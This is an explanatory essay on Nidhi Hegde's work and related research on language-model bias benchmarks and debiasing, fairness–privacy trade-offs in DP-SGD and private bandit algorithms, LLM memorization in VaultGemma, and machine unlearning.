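A stereotype score matters mainly if it predicts what a model does when people use it. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked this with seven models trained to follow instructions. They ran three short tests of gender stereotypes about occupations, then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners. The model that did best on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased in the writing tasks. Bias in one writing task didn't predict bias in the others either. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) likewise found that multiple-choice questions and story continuations gave inconsistent results.

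*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, using Chilean surnames. In one test, each model divided 100 points of probability among levels of social status, given only a surname. In another, it scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, academic places and legal aid whose files differed only in the name. Gemini assigned 62 more points to high status for elite surnames than for common ones, yet scored the applicants almost identically. Across the eight models, the correlation between status association and biased scoring was 0.201, which is not statistically significant.

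Eight models are too few to rule out a link between stereotypes and biased scoring. There was also little biased scoring to predict, since five models showed almost none and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. The study is better evidence that a model can contain a strong stereotype without scoring in a biased way than that stereotypes and biased scoring are unrelated.

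Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) at Apple seem to contradict this in *Bias after Prompting*. They argue that earlier studies found weak links because those studies measured built-in bias and behavior in different ways. The Apple team measured both by how much more often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains "he" rather than "she". With this measure, built-in bias and bias after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models tested.

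These findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Sivakumar and colleagues calculated the correlation across 40 occupations within each model. It shows that a model that associates "carpenter" with men before prompting will still do so afterward. It doesn't show how strong the bias will be or which of two models will be more biased. In Llama 3 70B, prompting without examples cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, even though the pattern across occupations stayed almost the same. The prompted task also used the same kind of sentence as the original test, so the two were much more alike than StereoSet and a bedtime story are.

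### Does debiasing carry over to newer models?

Even in BERT, debiasing can partly wear off. *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) reports that a debiased BERT's stereotype score rose slightly, from 53.20 to between 54.5 and 54.9, after fine-tuning on three new tasks.

The evidence from chat models is more discouraging. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, trained several of them on StereoSet's examples, then asked them questions with no good answer. One question asked who was productive in an office shared by a jogger and a wheelchair user, and Llama 3.1 chose the jogger. The researchers counted an answer as bias-free if it declined to choose or went against the stereotype. Training Llama on anti-stereotypical answers barely changed its share of bias-free answers, which went from 52.4% to 52.1%. Telling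 it to reason step by step and avoid bias raised the share to 82.8%. Subtracting a "bias" direction from its weights worked equally well, but Llama's accuracy on a test of cause and effect fell by 34 percentage points.

StereoSet's definition of fairness may be part of the problem. A model that always chose one of the two people at random would score about 50% on these questions and be perfectly unbiased by StereoSet's standard. People want a chat model to admit that it can't tell in these cases, and balancing stereotypes against anti-stereotypes doesn't teach it to do that.

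Reducing one bias can also affect others. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models of up to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion or profession. The combined StereoSet score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, and scores for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5%. This supports Gandhi and colleagues' decision to treat several biases together.

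The best evidence for FineDeb's general approach comes from Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Training only to make the stereotyped answer less likely badly overcorrected Gemma, which went from choosing the stereotype with 81% probability to choosing the opposite every time. Adding penalties for the gap between the two answers' probabilities and for drifting from the original model brought Gemma's probabilities to 45% and 55%.

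The researchers then fine-tuned the models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk. The debiased models treated men and women more equally in 23 of 27 comparisons, with no significant loss of accuracy. So changing a model's associations can make its later decisions fairer, at least for gender. Most of the gains were small, however, and on the credit data, the gap between men and women in Llama's rate of positive predictions grew from 5 percentage points to nearly 12.

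## How does she connect fairness with privacy and other kinds of trustworthiness?

People usually describe differential privacy as a trade-off, in which a developer gives up some accuracy to protect the people in the data. In a 2024 conversation with Dave Staszak, a machine learning scientist at Amii, Hegde suggested another view: "Maybe you should think of privacy as an objective itself." Then "you're trying to satisfy both", she said, referring to privacy and accuracy rather than fairness. Amii's *Meet Nidhi Hegde* (2024), an article about the conversation, mentions that the two also discussed new ways to reduce unfairness, but gives no details.

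She has linked privacy with fairness by treating both as things to design for from the start, rather than correct after a model is trained. In 2020 she told the University of Alberta that she wanted to create algorithms that are "private and fair by design", a phrase that her Amii profile repeats. Her call for developers to take more of the responsibility fits with this, since someone applying for a loan can't redesign the bank's model. But not all of her own work follows this principle, because FineDeb corrects a language model that Google had already trained.

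Her graduate course *CMPUT 622 Foundations of Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning* covers the link in more technical detail. In the fall 2024 version, students first learn the basic tools of learning theory, then use the same approach to study stability, privacy and fairness. An algorithm is stable if changing one training example hardly changes the model it produces. Differential privacy is a strict form of stability. Robustness is also about changes in the data, and the 2022 paper used DRO, a robustness tool, to pursue fairness.

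One definition of fairness is especially close to differential privacy. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) note in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that some of the earliest work on fairness defined it as giving similar outputs for similar inputs. This definition limits how much a decision changes when the applicant changes slightly, much as differential privacy limits how much a result changes when one record changes. Hegde's papers compare groups instead, and their connection to differential privacy is looser.

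The university also describes CMPUT 622 under what sounds like an older title, *Privacy and Fairness in ML*, with separate topics on defining each and on reducing privacy attacks and unfairness. In January 2027 Hegde is due to start teaching MMA 609, on the ethics and law of data analytics. According to the university's *Nidhi Hegde, PhD*, the course covers privacy and fairness along with interpretability (whether people can understand why a model gave an answer) and accountability (who is responsible for it).

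She seems, however, to study fairness and privacy separately. No title in dblp's list of her publications up to June 2024 (*Nidhi Hegde 0001*) combines the two, nor does any student topic listed by her research group, FORT Lab. A search for later papers and supervised theses also found none that did, though it could have missed one. The link therefore lies in how she frames the two subjects and in the mathematical tools they share.

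### Privacy and reward in DP-TS-UCB

Her privacy research gives an example of balancing two objectives. *Connecting Thompson Sampling and UCB* (2025), by Hu, Huang and three others, with Hegde as last author, studies bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. For example, a hospital choosing treatments for one patient after another wants to use the best treatment as often as possible, but has to try the others to find out which is best. Its regret is the reward it loses by not using the best one from the start. The sequence of choices could also reveal how a particular patient responded.

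Thompson sampling, a standard way to choose between options, draws a random guess for each option from a bell curve centred on its average reward so far, then picks the option with the highest guess. After n observations of an option, its curve has a variance of 1/n, so an option with few trials has a wide curve and sometimes gets a high guess. The same randomness helps to hide individual results, but the algorithm makes a new draw for every option in every round, and many draws reveal more about the data than one.

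Hu and colleagues' algorithm, DP-TS-UCB, makes two main changes. First, it limits the number of draws from each curve, then reuses the highest one. This optimistic figure works like an upper confidence bound, the "UCB" in the name, and ensures that the algorithm keeps exploring. Second, the algorithm uses each observation in only one estimate. After an option has produced 2 new observations, then 4, then 8, the algorithm averages only those new observations and discards the old average.

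A setting called α, between 0 and 1, controls the balance. For a million rounds, raising α from 0 to 1 cuts the permitted draws per curve from about 212,000 to 57 and makes each curve's variance about 14 times as large. The paper proves these two bounds, where T is the number of rounds, K the number of options and Δ the gap in average reward between the best option and the others:

privacy parameter η = √(2c₀ × T^(0.5(1−α)) × (ln T)^(1.5(1−α))), with c₀ ≈ 4.13

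regret = O(K × (ln T)^(1+α) / Δ)

The parameter η comes from a version of differential privacy based on bell curves. Working out from the algorithm's choices whether one patient's result had been different is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a standard bell curve centred on 0 or the same curve centred on η. A smaller η therefore means more privacy.

Without constants and logarithms, the privacy bound is T^(0.25(1−α)), which falls about 32-fold as α goes from 0 to 1 over a million rounds, while the regret bound rises about 14-fold. With the constants and logarithms included, η falls much further, from about 651 to 2.9, but the guarantees are weak even at the lower value. An η of 651 gives no meaningful protection, and at 2.9, someone choosing between two equally likely versions of a patient's result could still be right up to about 92% of the time. The guarantee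 at α = 1 does not, however, weaken as the number of rounds grows.

Earlier researchers had proved a bound of √(0.5T) for ordinary Thompson sampling. Hu and colleagues emphasize that their bound grows more slowly, even at α = 0. Because of the logarithms, though, their bound at α = 0 is only slightly lower for a million rounds (651 against about 707) and is higher for 100,000 rounds (320 against 224). The practical case for the new algorithm is stronger at α = 1. In a simulation with five options and a million rounds, its regret at α = 1 was much lower than that of a modified Thompson sampling algorithm with the same privacy guarantee, though at α = 0 it was slightly higher.

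All of this work still seems to involve trade-offs. The paper's subtitle is "More Efficient Trade-offs Between Privacy and Regret", and one of Hegde's earlier papers, on recommender systems, has "The Price of Privacy" in its title. FORT Lab's *Publications* also lists her privacy papers on reinforcement learning, changing graphs and an earlier bandit algorithm.

Hu and colleagues also cite a lower bound showing that a bandit algorithm with ε-differential privacy must have regret of at least the order of K ln(T)/Δ + K ln(T)/ε. The first term applies even without privacy. If the difference between the options, Δ, is 0.05 and ε is 0.5, the second term is only a tenth as large as the first, so privacy may add little regret. At ε = 0.01, the second term is five times as large as the first.

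Hegde's remark makes more sense as advice about design. Earlier private bandit algorithms, including hers from 2022, add noise to the data before choosing an action. DP-TS-UCB gets its privacy from randomness it already needs for exploration. Treating privacy as an objective can improve the available options in this way, but someone still has to set α.

### When privacy costs some groups more

Fairness is a third objective, and a model's average accuracy can hide a conflict between fairness and privacy. The standard way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD. For each training example, it computes a gradient, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error on that example. It shortens any gradient above a set length, then adds noise, so that no single person's data can change the model much. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged, but one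 of length 4 is shortened by three quarters.

Examples from small groups often have larger gradients because the model fits them less well. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that private training reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. Their gender classifier was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger when they trained it with DP-SGD.

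Hegde's 2022 fairness paper uses DRO, which gives extra weight to examples with high losses. DP-SGD works against this by limiting the influence of many of the same examples. But the two can be compatible. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites a study in which differential privacy sometimes reduced disparities when combined with training that protects the worst-off group.

Cummings and colleagues proved in 2019 that differential privacy sometimes rules out exactly equal error rates across groups, even for an algorithm with complete information about the population. The conflict arises because a private algorithm's set of possible outputs can't depend on the data. If it can produce a model from one data set, it must have some chance of producing the same model after one record changes. Repeated changes can turn the first data set into any other of the same size, including one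 for which that model is unfair. To avoid this, the algorithm must produce only models that are fair for every population, such as one that accepts everybody. Cummings and colleagues also showed that a private algorithm can be approximately fair with high probability, and they gave an efficient one that is still useful.

More recent experiments suggest that the harm from private training is common but not universal. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with DP-SGD on five data sets, covering income, bar exams, re-arrest, employment and photographs of faces. With ε = 5 and the same training settings, private training reduced overall accuracy on all five. It significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on three data sets, and the gap in error rates (separation) on three, though not exactly the same three. It widened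 the gap in acceptance rates (independence) on two. A developer who checks only one of these measures could therefore miss damage to another.

Demelius and colleagues found that reusing settings suited to ordinary training, such as the learning rate, only partly explains these disparities, though an earlier study had suggested it was the main cause. Choosing settings for the private model's own accuracy narrowed its accuracy gap on three of the five data sets but eliminated the added disparity on just one. Each search for better settings also leaks some private information, which a full accounting of the privacy loss would have to include.

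On several data sets, the private models with higher overall accuracy also had smaller gaps between groups. This gives some support to Hegde's idea of designing for several goals together, since greater accuracy didn't have to mean less fairness at a fixed level of privacy. Very strong privacy can also narrow the gaps, but by making the model so random that it performs badly for everyone.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces unequal errors to imbalanced data, the shortening of gradients, and differences in how strongly each group's features appear in the data. Giving every group the same number of examples would therefore not necessarily solve the problem. Demelius and colleagues note that even an overrepresented group can be at a disadvantage if its gradients are larger.

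Privacy protection can also be unequal. According to *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, underrepresented groups are often easier targets for membership inference, the attempt to find out whether someone's data was used in training. Differential privacy doesn't always even out the risk. *FinP* (2025) tested it in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In one test, differential privacy cut the model's accuracy by 34.7% but an attack's success by only 2.7%, and an index of how unequally the risk fell on participants got 11.1% worse.

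*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reports that a modified DP-SGD reduced differences in privacy risk between groups. In over 90% of cases, it did so without increasing the risk for groups that were already better protected. Accuracy fell slightly, and any unfairness in the model's decisions remained. Equal privacy protection and equal treatment in decisions are thus separate goals, and a model described as "private and fair" could meet only one of them.

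### Checking fairness takes sensitive data

Fairness and privacy can also conflict over what data to collect. An auditor who compares how a model treats people of different races needs to know or estimate each person's race, which some people may prefer to keep private.

In *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues address cases where a model must not discriminate by race but the law restricts or forbids collecting data on race. They designed two algorithms that combine differential privacy with separation. Only the simpler one requires a person's group membership when it makes a decision, which could itself count as unequal treatment. They found trade-offs that appear only when a developer demands privacy, fairness and accuracy together, and these can be milder if the model may use group membership. Not being allowed to use group membership also reduced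 the DRO model's accuracy in the 2022 experiment.

DRO helps with the collection problem because it trains without group labels. This privacy benefit is an inference from the method, since Peet-Pare and colleagues argue mainly that the labels are often missing, not that people have a right to withhold them. The benefit is also partial, because without labels nobody can check whether the finished model treats the groups fairly. DRO doesn't protect the other data either, and it could even make unusual people's presence in the training data easier to detect because it gives them more weight.

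An auditor could collect the labels and publish only noisy results. If the noise changes each group's count of wrong decisions by 10 on average, it shifts the error rate by one percentage point in a group of 1,000, which may not matter, but by 50 points in a group of 20, enough to make an excellent model look terrible. The audit would be least reliable for the smallest groups, which are often the ones that most need it. A company could combine several years of data or accept weaker privacy, but both options have drawbacks. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) addresses this problem for commercial systems.

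### Language models and the right to be forgotten

Hegde told Staszak in 2024 that differential privacy as originally conceived "doesn't really apply anymore" to large language models. She said these models can memorize text from their training data and that the kinds of breach are different.

VaultGemma, a small language model that Google released in September 2025, is a good test of this. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD, then gave it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50 tokens. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested it on passages that models are more likely to memorize, each appearing at least five times in the Pile, a large text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a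 larger model made in a similar way but without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

These results are consistent with the privacy guarantee, which covers one record at a time. If ε is 1 for a single record, it is 5 for a passage that appears in five records. The passage can then change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 148, instead of about 2.7. A phone number that appears on many web pages would get similarly weak protection.

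Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for contact details of people with common first names. Two answers contained details of real people. The researchers couldn't check whether those details came from the training data, so this is weak evidence of memorization.

Hegde's claim was too strong if she meant that differential privacy no longer helps. It seems to prevent a model from memorizing most passages that appear only once and to make it memorize repeated ones less. But she was right that a guarantee about single records doesn't suit text well, because facts about a person can appear many times and in other people's writing.

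Her point about different kinds of breach has held up better. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, describe five kinds of privacy incident involving language models, only one of which is leaking training data. Another is finding scattered public information. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat, the sort of detail people use to recover passwords, in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Differential privacy in training would not have prevented this, because the tool found the name online. Hegde's definition of privacy, based on what observers can infer, covers many of these threats better than differential privacy, the mathematical tool she has mostly worked with.

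Mireshghallah and Li also reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025. They found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or cryptographic protection for chats, while fewer than 8% dealt with leaks by AI agents, inferences about people's characteristics or the gathering of public information.

Hegde is also interested in machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. Laws on the "right to be forgotten" could require this, and she told Staszak that differential privacy might help. If one person's record hardly affected the model, there is little to remove. But this protection weakens as more people ask for deletion, and it doesn't cover facts that also appear in many other people's records.

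She said this work was at an early stage but added that "early stages don't last long". Two years later, some basic doubts remain about whether unlearning deletes information or only suppresses it. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) cites several papers on this question, including one on whether language models can recover what they have supposedly unlearned.

Unlearning could also make a model less fair. If members of a small group asked for their data to be deleted more often than other people did, perhaps because they had more to fear from exposure, the model would have less data about the group and might serve its remaining members less well. The same problem arises with the speech recognizer that drives away speakers with a minority accent, except that here people would leave to protect their privacy.
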